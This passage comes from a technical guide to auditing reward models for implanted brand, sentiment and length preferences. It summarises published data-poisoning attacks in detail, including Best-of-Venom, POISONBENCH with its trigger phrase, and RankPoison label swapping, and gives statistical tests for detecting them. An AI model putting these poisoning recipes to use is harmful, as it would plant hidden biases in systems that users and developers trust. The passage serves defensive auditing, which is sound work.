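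The contrast is less precise than a single reward difference because it combines noise from four scores instead of two. If the noise is independent across scores, the auditor needs about twice as many prompts to reach the same precision.

### Choosing the control and the wording

If the target company is famous, the control should be famous too. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten ordinary reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten scored common words higher than rare ones, and five still did after the researchers adjusted for the words' sentiment. A household name could therefore score higher than an obscure one without any tampering. This matters most for the effect of naming the company, because a fixed bonus for a familiar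 name cancels in the contrast.

The auditor can use many imperfect controls instead of one perfect one. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), a study of accidental brand bias in AI search engines, fits a line that predicts how often an engine mentions a brand from the brand's popularity. An auditor could similarly fit a line that predicts a company's average score from its popularity, using 20 companies. An implanted preference for the target company should put it well above the line, since the line already accounts for fame.

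Even a clean reward model may show a nonzero contrast, especially on controversial subjects. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxes but left-leaning ones higher on climate, energy and labour unions. A clean model may similarly score praise of an oil company lower than praise of a bakery, so the control should come from the same industry. Groups of people are even harder to test. Christian and colleagues compared the ten models' rankings of more than 7,000 items with rankings by users of a public website. "Black people" ranked about 200th for the users and, on average, about 6,600th for the models. For targets like these, the auditor should also calculate the contrast on a reference model, standardise both contrasts and take the difference.

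*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines sentiment bias as a difference in judgement caused by emotional tone rather than factual correctness. To keep correctness from affecting the comparison, the auditor needs claims that are equally plausible for both companies. "Brightwell has recalled its tablets twice" is a poor test sentence if Larkfield has never recalled anything.

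The wording of the question also affects the scores. When "greatest" was changed to "worst" in the one-word question, the models in Christian and colleagues' study scored negative words higher. Similarly, a user who asks which tablets to avoid is asking for criticism. The control uses the same question, so this effect mostly cancels in the contrast, but it would distort a comparison of praise and criticism for Brightwell alone.

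The auditor should also vary the reason given for the praise. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) does this in a test of language models. For each of three pairs of competing entities, the researchers wrote 60 short texts favouring one over the other for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 for the poisoned training data and kept 20 for testing. The test compares the probability the model assigns to each text with the probability it assigns to the same text with the two names swapped. An auditor can score such pairs of texts with a reward model.

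### Six entities, two sentiments, two datasets

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a poisoning experiment close to the four-version design. Their targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. For each target, they tried to implant a preference for positive mentions in one reward model and for negative mentions in another. They did this on two datasets, making 24 attacks. One dataset contains 44,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an assistant. The other, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), contains 349,000 pairs of Reddit answers ranked by users' votes.

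To write the poisoned replies, the researchers gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, a prompt and its preferred reply. They asked for a similar reply by someone with a positive or negative view of the target. They then added three kinds of preference pair:

- A reply with the target in the desired sentiment beats the reply that people had originally rejected (1,000 pairs in HH-RLHF and 2,000 in SHP).
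- The same kind of reply beats one that mentions the target in the opposite sentiment (500 and 750 pairs).
- The originally rejected reply beats one that mentions the target in the opposite sentiment (500 and 750 pairs).

The additions came to 4.6% of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP. The researchers trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on the clean and poisoned data. The table shows the percentage of the time these models preferred the version named first in each row, averaged over the six entities.

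| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply people preferred over reply they rejected | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Entity version over original preferred reply, all attacks | 22.2 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 89.8 |
| The same, positive attacks only | 30.5 | 95.2 | 62.1 | 91.2 |
| The same, negative attacks only | 13.9 | 80.4 | 67.4 | 88.5 |
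| Positive mention over negative, positive attacks | 64.4 | 95.5 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| Negative mention over positive, negative attacks | 35.0 | 88.2 | 52.2 | 92.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a standard benchmark would not have detected any of these implants. Comparing the entity version with the original preferred reply reveals them clearly. This is also a demanding test, because the poisoned training pairs never compared an entity version with a reply that people had preferred.

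### What the clean models add

Poisoning had a larger effect on HH-RLHF than on SHP, although the poisoned models preferred the entity version at similar rates (87.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.8% on SHP). Compared with the clean models, poisoning raised this preference by 65.6 percentage points on HH-RLHF but only 25.1 points on SHP, where the clean model already preferred the entity version. The odds of preferring it rose by a factor of roughly 25 on HH-RLHF and 5 on SHP. Part of the gap may come from the smaller share of poisoned data in SHP.

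If 50% were the baseline, the clean SHP model's rate of 64.7% would look like a modest implanted preference. The clean rate on HH-RLHF is 22.2%, so an implant that doubled it to 44.4% would still look like a dislike of the entity.

Sentiment needs its own baseline because a clean reward model can already favour positive mentions. The clean HH-RLHF model chose the positive version 64.4% of the time in one set of texts and 65.0% in the other, where it chose the negative version 35.0% of the time. Averaging its rates for the desired sentiment across the positive and negative attacks (64.4% and 35.0%) gives 49.7%, which wrongly suggests that it had no preference.

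Relative to the clean model, the positive and negative attacks on HH-RLHF were about equally successful at controlling sentiment. The positive attacks multiplied the odds of choosing the desired sentiment by about 12 and the negative attacks by about 14, though these figures are approximate because they come from averages over six entities. The positive attacks look more successful when both are compared with 50%, at 95.5% versus 88.2%, because the clean model already favoured positive sentiment.

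Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found a smaller effect of sentiment when they compared unmatched positive and negative responses than when they used double rewriting. An auditor who estimated the baseline effect from unedited responses could therefore set it too low and conclude that an ordinary preference for positive tone had been implanted.

### Length, polish and relevance

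The entity versions differ from the originals in length as well as in the entity. Baumgärtner and colleagues discarded rewrites more than 1.5 times as long as the original, but those they kept could still be much longer. A rule that always picked the longer reply would choose the entity version in 76.8% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and 56.8% of the SHP ones.

On SHP, length may explain part of the clean model's 64.7%. The longer of two ordinary replies was preferred in 62.3% of SHP pairs, so a reward model trained on them could learn to score longer replies higher. PaLM 2 may also have polished the Reddit comments it rewrote, which could explain some of the rest.

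Length cannot explain the clean rate on HH-RLHF, where the entity version was usually longer and usually lost. The published examples suggest that it lost because the entity had little to do with the question. When a user asks for a major battle of the American Civil War, the rewrite names the "Pfizer Vaccine" and dates it to 2020–2021. Another user asks how to avoid wrinkles and gets a sentence about Coca-Cola preventing thirst. A clean reward model should prefer the original in both cases. These texts are suitable for testing whether an attack works, but an auditor would do better with questions where a company name is relevant.

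The clean and poisoned models scored the same texts, so differences in length and quality cannot by themselves explain the rise after poisoning. But the poisoned models may also have learned a mild preference for PaLM 2's style. PaLM 2 wrote every poisoned winner except in the pairs where the rejected reply beat an opposite-sentiment mention. On HH-RLHF, its writing therefore beat an ordinary reply in 1,000 added pairs and lost to an ordinary reply in 500. A preference for its style would inflate the measured preference for the entity, because the entity versions in the test also came from PaLM 2.

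### Praise or any mention

The same experiment shows how easily a reward model learns to favour any mention of the target when the attacker wanted it to favour praise. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained some reward models on HH-RLHF with only the 1,000 pairs in which the desired mention beats a rejected reply. In the positive attacks, the poisoned data contained only praise of the target. The models preferred praise to the original reply in 99.8% of comparisons, but also preferred criticism to the original in 99.1%.

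When praise and criticism were compared directly, these models chose praise 77.5% of the time, against 64.4% for the clean model. Almost all of what they had learned was to reward the entity's name. An auditor who tested only praise would have missed this and reported a nearly perfect preference for praise.

Halving the poisoned data had a similar effect. With 1,000 added pairs of all three kinds instead of 2,000, the preference for the entity version over the original fell only slightly, from 87.8% to 86.2%. But in the negative attacks, the models chose the negative mention over the positive one only 34.7% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the clean rate, 35.0%. The models had learned to reward mentions of the entity, but not negative sentiment towards it. A preference tied to sentiment seems to take more poisoned data than a preference for a name, so an auditor should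 expect some attempts to implant a sentiment preference to produce only a preference for the name.

Hahm and colleagues, who trained a language model to put the word "AI" into its better answers, did the same with promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. In 37–39% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer promoted the brand, while in at most 0.16% only the rejected answer did. Best-of-N selection with reward models trained on these pairs favoured answers that promoted the brands. The researchers detected promotion by looking for the brand name, so the result doesn't show whether the reward models favoured praise or any mention of the brand. Nothing in the training called for answers that criticised the brands, and in *Best-of-Venom* reward models trained without such criticism learned to favour any mention.

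### Testing a similar entity

To check whether the implants were specific to their targets, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target in the finished texts with a similar entity, such as Coca-Cola with Pepsi and Shell with BP. The entity version's win rate against the original fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP.

The conclusion that the reward models are sensitive to the entity is right, but the clean rates complicate it. On HH-RLHF, the clean model chose the original target's version only 22.2% of the time. If it would have chosen the swapped versions about as often, poisoning raised the preference for an entity the attacker never mentioned by about 42 points, more than half the rise for the target itself.

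The size of this spillover varied enormously, as these cases show.

| Dataset and attack | Replacement | Target version beats original | Replacement version beats original |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise of Antifa | FARC | 94.0% | 55.7% |
| HH-RLHF, praise of refugees | Migrants | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| HH-RLHF, criticism of Planned Parenthood | Family planning clinics | 91.9% | 39.0% |
| SHP, criticism of Coca-Cola | Pepsi | 87.1% | 86.9% |

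An auditor who tested for that last implant with Pepsi as the only control would have found a difference of 0.2 points and probably concluded that the reward model had no implanted preference. The spillover may come from the similarity between the two companies, the typical wording of attacks on soft drinks, or PaLM 2's style, which the swapped texts share. A rewrite by PaLM 2 that names no company would help separate the effect of style from the other two.

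An auditor can guard against spillover by using controls that vary in their similarity to the target. For Coca-Cola, these might be Pepsi, a coffee chain and a maker of kitchen appliances. If the contrast grows as the controls become less similar, the implant has probably spread to the target's competitors. Less similar controls are also less well matched, so a reference model has to score the same texts.

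With the swapped texts, the published results cover only three of the four versions. The replacement entity appears with the desired sentiment but not the opposite one, so the results cannot show, for instance, whether the model that favoured praise of refugees also favoured criticism of migrants.

### From the reward model to the language model

Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested whether the implanted preferences carried over to a language model. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on the preferred replies, including the poisoned ones. They then ran three rounds of best-of-N selection with the poisoned reward model, sampling 32 replies to each prompt and training the language model on the highest-scoring ones. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target with the desired sentiment became more common and appeared in at least 10% of replies.

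By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Positive attacks were far stronger than negative ones. After the third round, all six on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP produced the desired mention in more than 93% of replies, whatever the user had asked. The best negative attack reached 75.2%.

The paired test on the reward model partly predicted these results. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model scored the entity version above the original in at least 82.8% of comparisons. The exception was criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, where the figure was 71.4%. That attack only just succeeded, with the desired mention appearing in 11.2% of replies.

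In this experiment, a rate of at least 82.8% was almost necessary for a reward model to pass on its preference, but it wasn't sufficient. Three of the 20 reward models that reached it failed to pass theirs on. One of them scored praise of Coca-Cola above the original in 94.0% of SHP comparisons, yet the language model praised Coca-Cola in only 6.1% of its replies after three rounds. The exact threshold also means little outside this experiment. It is the lowest rate among the successes, apart from the exception, and it depends on how clumsy the rewrites were and how highly the clean model scored them. An auditor with more natural texts would get a different threshold.

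The three attacks probably failed because selection can only favour a mention that appears in one of the sampled replies. Before the first round, the language models in these attacks produced the desired mention in 3.2% to 5.3% of replies. Every attack that began above 5.3% succeeded, as did a few that began lower.

The implant in the reward model still mattered. A clean reward model choosing among the poisoned language model's replies picked few that mentioned the target until most of the replies did. The researchers suggest using separate data sources for fine-tuning the language model and training the reward model, so that an attacker would need to poison both.

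A paired test can also miss a brand preference that training will amplify. The four outside reward models penalised the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' matched pairs. They still gave higher scores to the tampered language model's answers that contained the word, because those answers were usually better. Skywork-V2-8B gave answers with the word an average score of −6.34, compared with −37.4 for those without it. Best-of-N selection with these reward models therefore made the word more common.

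### Inserted entities without a separate reward model

Developers who use direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the language model on preference pairs without building a reward model. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested how easily an attacker can insert an entity into the replies of a model trained this way. They had GPT-4o-mini revise preferred replies in HH-RLHF to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration "smoothly and naturally", and ended each poisoned prompt with "What do you think?" as a trigger. The revised reply was always preferred to the rejected one. They poisoned 3% of the data and trained 22 language models.

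The attack's effect is the share of replies that mention the entity when the trigger is present, minus the share for a model trained on clean data. Its average over the four entities ranged from 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the effect was 31.0 points with 7 billion parameters, 78.3 with 14 billion and 54.0 with 32 billion.

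The attack's effect depended as much on the entity as on the model. The same attack raised mentions of Trump by 95.9 points in Llama-2-7B but mentions of Tesla by only 4.3. Finding no effect for one brand is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to an attack using another. Without the trigger, mentions usually stayed within two points of the clean rate, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have seen almost no sign of the attack in the replies.

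The revised replies carried no required sentiment, so this attack aims at mentions, and the auditor can probe for it with the same second difference as for other prompt triggers. A model trained by DPO has an implicit reward that can serve as the score:

implicit reward = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to reply y after prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability from the model before DPO, and β is a constant set in training. Subtracting the earlier model's log probability matters because unusual names make any reply less probable, whether or not an attacker has touched the data.

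This probe may reveal a preference that the model's replies barely show. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers adapted Fu and colleagues' procedure, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. They compared the probabilities of the two replies in each pair and found that the models had learned the poisoned preference. Yet on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. DPO rewards a model for making the winning reply more probable relative to the losing one, but both can remain unlikely. An auditor who only counted brand names in the Qwen model's replies could easily have missed the preference.

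## Probing for a preference for length

An auditor can replace one company name with another and leave the rest of a response alone, but can't change only the response's length. Any words added to lengthen it must give new information, repeat information or be filler, and each of these also changes how good the response is.

### Three ways to lengthen an answer

Suppose the answer to the kettle question is "Add a descaling tablet and wait an hour", and the reward model gives it a score of 1.2. The table shows invented scores for three edits that each add eight words to this answer.

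| Edit | Added sentence | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | "Add a descaling tablet and wait an hour." | 0.9 |
| Padding | "It is worth keeping this advice in mind." | 1.3 |
| Elaborating | "Then rinse the kettle twice with clean water." | 1.8 |

Repeating parts of a response tests whether the reward model favours extra text even when it adds no information and looks like a mistake. Padding the response tests whether the model favours fluent but empty sentences, although the added sentences can also change the tone. Elaborating makes the answer more useful, so a good reward model should raise the score, and a rise is not evidence of bias.

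An auditor who tested only the elaborated version would find a gain of 0.6 points and might call it a length bias, while one who tested only the repeated version would find a loss of 0.3 and conclude that the model prefers shorter responses. The elaborated and padded versions are equally long, so the 0.5-point difference between them measures how much more the rinsing instruction adds to the score than an empty sentence does. The 0.1-point gain from padding still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a penalty for adding no information may partly offset a bonus for length.

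A preference for length itself should raise the scores of the repeated, padded and elaborated versions by about the same amount, which can be checked against a reference model. If the suspect model's reward differences exceed the reference's by, say, 0.4 for all three versions, the suspect probably rewards length. If only the elaborated version gains, the suspect probably rewards detail more than the reference does.

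### RankPoison

Longer answers are a realistic goal for an attacker because many companies charge for language models by the token. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, implanted a preference for length with an attack called RankPoison, which only swaps preference labels and adds no text. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs, with its labels for harmlessness. The attack chooses which labels to swap in three steps:

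1. Keep only the pairs in which the preferred response is shorter than the rejected one.
2. Score both responses with a clean reward model, and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, up to 25% of the training data. Swapping these labels should do little damage to the reward model's judgement of safety.
3. From these, take the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the training data, and swap their labels.

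The researchers then trained reward models based on LLaMA-7B and used them to train language models by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also swapped the labels on a random 5% drawn from the pairs that passed the first step.

| Measure | Clean | Random swaps | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs in which the longer response scores higher | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
| Test pairs in which the safer response scores higher | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |
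| Average length of the language model's answers, in tokens | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Harmful answers | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |

The poisoned reward model scored the longer response higher in 50.17% of pairs. The implanted preference is visible only in comparison with the clean model, which favoured the shorter response, presumably because safe answers in this dataset are often brief refusals. An auditor who took 50% as the baseline would have judged the poisoned model less biased than the clean one.

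A shift of less than 9 percentage points in the reward model's preference for longer responses made the language model's answers 36% longer on average. But the size of the shift is a poor predictor of its effect on training. Among reward models trained for one, two or three passes through the data, the one trained for a single pass had the strongest preference for longer responses but produced the shortest answers after reinforcement learning.

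The attack had to swap at least 3% of labels to work, and failed at 1%. It worked about as well with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and on Anthropic's harmlessness data. It barely worked with the language model OPT-6.7B, whose answers were longer than the clean model's only 50.20% of the time.

These tests compared ordinary responses of different lengths, so they don't show which kind of lengthening the poisoned reward model scores higher. The published answers hint that it may be repetition. The clean language model refused to explain how to hotwire a car in 88 tokens, and the poisoned one refused in 136. Much of the added text in the longer refusal is repetition, and it uses the phrase "against the law" three times instead of once. But the long responses in the swapped pairs were ordinary ones, which probably contained elaboration and padding too, so an auditor should test all three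 edits.

### The dispute over natural length bias

To recognise an implanted preference for length, an auditor needs to know how strongly untampered reward models favour longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference data, so untampered models probably favour them to some degree. Some of this preference is justified, because longer responses tend to contain more content.

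Reber and colleagues argue that much of the reported length bias comes from how people measure it. They tested several leading reward models on film reviews and on answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. Comparing unrelated long and short texts gave much larger effects of length than their double-rewrite method did.

The main check on the method used the film-review classifier described earlier. The sample had 9,374 reviews according to the text, but the counts in the table add up to 9,148. As length and positive sentiment became more closely linked, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate did not change. This shows that the double rewrite doesn't produce a false effect of length, but not that it would measure a real one correctly.

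The comparison of two reward models matters more in practice. NCSOFT built its reward model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including one towards length. According to the simple comparison, the new model had greatly reduced the length bias. The double rewrite showed a smaller improvement, partly because FsfairX had less bias to correct than people thought. It also suggested that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

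Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers with their ArmoRM scores. Making an answer longer raises the score by an average of 0.019 with a single rewrite but only 0.002 with the double rewrite. In one example, a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives scores 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scores 0.174, and its shortened rewrite of that version still scores 0.163. Most of the gain remained after the shortening, so it came from something other than length, such as tidier formatting or explanations that GPT-4o added and then kept.

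This evidence is limited because GPT-4o was told only to write a "longer" answer and could choose how to lengthen it. The estimate therefore mixes the effects of elaboration and padding, and even if the average is small, the reward model could be rewarding one and penalizing the other.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate content from verbosity and still found a length bias to correct. They started with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant. The first kind kept the meaning but matched the length of the other response in the pair, by adding or removing filler, redundant phrases and repeated points, or by paraphrasing and reformatting. The second kind kept the length but changed the content, for example by replacing facts or removing details.

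The researchers scored each original pair with a reward model, then swapped in the variants with the same meaning. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of these swaps reversed the reward model's preference. By this definition, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were length-biased. For most pairs, either almost all of the swaps reversed the preference or almost none did.

That figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward models make mistakes about length, for several reasons:

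- The researchers selected pairs in which length was likely to matter.
- They report no control in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote a response at its original length, so some reversals may come from its style.
- They name the scoring model only as OpenLLaMA-3B, which elsewhere in the paper is a language model without any preference training.
- The edits didn't always preserve the content. One variant was supposed to repeat what an answer said about a musician's album sales, but added that they were "showcasing his enduring popularity and influence".

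The classifier used to check whether the meaning had survived provides only weak evidence that it had. The researchers trained it to tell the two kinds of variant apart, using the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini as the correct labels, and it approved nearly all the variants.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, an existing reward model scored that response higher only 24.9% of the time. After full retraining on the variants, it did so 49.3% of the time. This is no better than chance, so retraining removed a strong preference for length, but the result doesn't show that the model became better at judging quality. Language models trained with the corrected reward models wrote answers about half as long, and their length-adjusted win rate roughly doubled, from 19% to 36–37%.

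A later study by Fein and colleagues helps reconcile the two positions. They had a language model write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and then expand them to 477 words. They checked how often each version beat a wrong solution of 184 words. Length made a significant difference for all five reward models, but the older DeBERTa model favoured the padded solutions while several newer ones penalised them.

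Skywork-V2-8B was among the models that had overcorrected in this way, yet its scores rose with length across the unrelated responses in RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.267. The simple comparison therefore gave the wrong direction for the edit's effect. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and measured the correlation within each prompt, its absolute value averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

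Reber and colleagues therefore seem to be right that comparing unrelated responses exaggerates length bias, but wrong if they mean that little of the bias remains without such comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which also used double rewriting, reward models scored the longer version higher far more often than people preferred it. Added length raises or lowers the scores of ordinary reward models, depending on the model and on the content of the added text.

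Removing a reward model's reaction to length altogether can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which two common corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

### Reward as a function of added length

A single reward difference for "longer" is hard to interpret because it depends on how much text the auditor added. For an edit of kind k that adds n tokens, the auditor can calculate

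G_k(n) = average of [R(x, y with n added tokens of kind k) − R(x, y)] / s,

where s is the standard deviation of scores for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Dividing G_k(n) by n gives the reward per added token.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez estimated a similar rate by fitting a straight line. On pairs of short texts about utilitarian judgements, each extra token raised the log-odds that a reward model would prefer the longer text by 0.07 to 0.14. Ten extra tokens therefore multiplied the odds by 2 to 4. If the line continued, 100 extra tokens would multiply them by about 1,100 to 1.2 million, which is absurd, so a rate measured on short texts can't be extended to long ones.

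In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from response length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply with length for short responses, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. They used ordinary responses, so the curve combines the effects of length and content. An auditor can draw a separate curve for each of the three edits.

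The table shows invented results for padding, in standard deviations.

| Added tokens | Suspect | Reference | Suspect minus reference | Difference per 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.30 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | +0.45 | +0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 200 | +0.40 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 400 | +0.10 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

An auditor who added only 400 tokens and had no reference model would find a gain of 0.10 and probably ignore it. But the reference model penalises that much padding heavily, so the suspect's small gain is unusual. The difference between the two models stops growing after 200 tokens, so a language model trained on the suspect's scores would gain little more from padding its answers beyond that than one trained on the reference's.

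Several details can distort the curve:

- **Starting length.** Fifty tokens more than double a 40-token answer but hardly change a 400-token one, so the auditor should draw separate curves for short and long originals.
- **Token counts.** Reward models split text into tokens differently, so the auditor should count with one tokenizer throughout.
- **Choice of padding.** Drawing empty sentences at random from a large pool prevents one favoured phrase from producing the whole effect.
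- **Input limits.** Some reward models cut off long inputs. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on at most 512 tokens, for example. Beyond such a limit the curve may go flat simply because the model never receives the added text.

### When the implant copies a natural bias

Wang, Wu and colleagues also used RankPoison to implant a preference for exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the language model's answers rose from 1.70% to 76.31%, which is easy to notice. An increase in answer length from 63 to 86 tokens is much less conspicuous, because ordinary training often makes answers longer too.

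With this probe, an auditor can recognise an implant only if it moves the suspect outside the range of ordinary reward models, and for length that range is wide. Suppose padding changes the scores of five reference models by between −0.4 and +0.5 standard deviations. An implant that adds 0.3 could move the effect of padding on the suspect's scores from 0 to 0.3, which is still inside the range. An implant of the same size would be obvious if it favoured a meaningless phrase whose effects on the reference models all lay between −0.05 and 0.05.

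The implanted preference is also hard to detect in the training data. Many annotators prefer longer answers, and RankPoison swaps labels only where a clean reward model gives the two responses similar scores, so each swapped label could be an honest judgement. Removing the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted worst shortened the average answer only from 85.63 to 76.83 tokens, still well above the clean model's 63.10.

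The best reference is again a reward model built on the same language model but trained on more trustworthy preference data. Without one, an auditor may be able to show that a preference for length is excessive, but not that someone planted it. A developer can still correct the preference, because padded answers are equally bad for users whatever the cause.

An implanted length preference is easier to recognise if it depends on a condition that wouldn't affect natural length bias. In another version of the attack, Wang, Wu and colleagues swapped labels only for prompts containing the word "How". The table shows how often each reward model scored the longer response higher.

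| Reward model | Prompts with "How" | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.89% | 43.55% |
| Poisoned | 64.82% | 44.32% |

On prompts without "How", the two models favour the longer response almost equally often. With "How", the poisoned model favours it about twice as often as the clean one. The word raises the poisoned model's rate from 44.32% to 64.82% and lowers the clean model's from 43.55% to 32.89%, so the second difference is about 31 percentage points.

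Questions with "How" may also call for different answers from other questions. An auditor can control for this by wording the same question in two ways, such as "How do I descale a kettle?" and "What should I do to descale a kettle?", and plotting the length curves for the same responses under both prompts. An ordinary preference for detailed instructions should produce similar curves, whereas a preference tied to the word "How" should make the curve steeper only for the "How" prompt.

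## False-positive rates

An auditor can wrongly report an implanted preference for two reasons. A chance false positive is a reward difference that arises only from which prompts and responses happened to be sampled, so it would probably vanish in a new sample. A natural-preference false positive is a real difference that nobody implanted, and it would return in any sample.

Larger samples help only with false positives caused by chance. Suppose the reward difference from an edit has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, and the auditor flags the edit if the average difference is significantly above zero at the 5% level. The table shows how often the auditor would flag the edit.

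| Prompts | Edit with no effect | Natural sensitivity of 0.1 points | Implant worth 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 80% |
| 400 | 5% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1,600 | 5% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 6,400 | 5% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The false-positive rate for an edit with no effect stays at 5% because the auditor chose that threshold. With more prompts, the auditor can use a stricter one. With 400 prompts, a threshold of 0.1% would still catch the implant 97% of the time. But adding prompts does not help with the natural sensitivity of 0.1 points, which becomes easier to detect as the sample grows. Ordinary reward models react at least slightly to most edits, so a large enough audit that compares results with zero will flag almost every attribute that raises their scores.

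### Two tests for an average difference

The usual test is the paired t-test. Suppose an auditor adds a company name to the answers to five prompts.

1. Subtract the scores to get one reward difference per prompt, such as 0.8, 0.5, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.3.
2. Average the differences, which gives 0.5.
3. Divide their standard deviation, 0.495, by the square root of the number of prompts. The result, 0.221, is the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between samples.
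4. Divide the average by the standard error to get t = 2.26.
5. Look up how often t would be at least this large if the true average were zero. This is the p-value, and for five prompts it is 4.3%.

The lookup assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which matters most when there are few prompts or a few huge differences.

The sign-flipping permutation test avoids this assumption. If the edit has no effect, the edited and unedited versions are interchangeable, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The auditor therefore computes the average for every combination of signs. Of the 32 combinations for five differences, only the observed one and the one with all five differences positive average 0.5 or more. The p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, so this test would not flag the company name at the 5% level, although the t-test would.

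With 137 prompts there are far too many combinations to try, so the auditor samples B of them at random and counts the number, c, that give a result at least as large as the real one. Zang and colleagues use the formula

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1),

which counts the real result as one of the combinations. Leaving out the added ones would allow a p-value of zero. With 1,000 random flips and a threshold of 0.005%, it would also raise the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, which is 20 times the intended rate. With the formula, the auditor needs at least 19,999 flips before any result can reach that threshold.

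Zang and colleagues prefer sign flipping to the t-test because the differences they measured often failed a normality test. They compared both methods with the Wilcoxon test, which uses only signs and ranks, across ten kinds of edit. The p-values from sign flipping had rank correlations above 0.85 with Wilcoxon's for every edit, while those from the t-test had correlations between −0.02 and 0.71. This gap is surprising because the two methods use the same t statistic and usually agree closely on large samples, so they may not have been compared under the same conditions. Sign flipping is still the safer choice, and it adds almost no computation because the auditor doesn't have to score any text again.

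Neither test can correct for a badly built pair, so the auditor should apply them to double rewrites or to the difference between the candidate edit and a placebo edit.

### Counting prompts instead of rewrites

Both tests assume that the differences are independent, but differences from several rewrites of answers to the same prompt are correlated, because a prompt that suits the edit tends to raise all of them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found this kind of correlation between their three rewriters.

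Suppose an auditor has 40 prompts and makes ten rewrites for each, and the differences within a prompt have a correlation of 0.6. The 400 differences then carry about as much information as 62.5 independent ones (400 / (1 + 9 × 0.6)). A test that treats all 400 as independent would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

The remedy is to average the ten differences for each prompt and test the 40 averages. In a permutation test, the auditor can instead flip the signs of all ten of a prompt's differences together. Extra rewrites still reduce the noise in each average, but new prompts help more.

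Even prompts may not be fully independent. Wang and colleagues had one language model invent scenarios within a topic and another write several prompts for each scenario. If prompts from the same scenario give similar differences, the auditor should average the differences within each scenario and treat each average as one observation.

### How many prompts an audit needs

The auditor can estimate the required number of prompts from

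n = [(z₁ + z₂) × s / δ]².

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences across prompts, which a small pilot can estimate, and δ is the smallest effect worth finding. The threshold determines z₁, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%. The power, which is the chance of flagging an effect of size δ, determines z₂, which is 1.282 for 90% power.

With a spread of 2 and an effect of 0.5, the auditor needs (2.927 × 4)², or about 137 prompts. Finding an effect half as large takes four times as many. An auditor who also wants to detect a preference against the attribute needs a two-sided test, which takes about 168 prompts for an effect of 0.5.

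Testing 1,000 attributes requires a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 1,000 gives 0.005%, for which z₁ is 3.891 and each attribute needs about 428 prompts, only about three times as many as at 5%.

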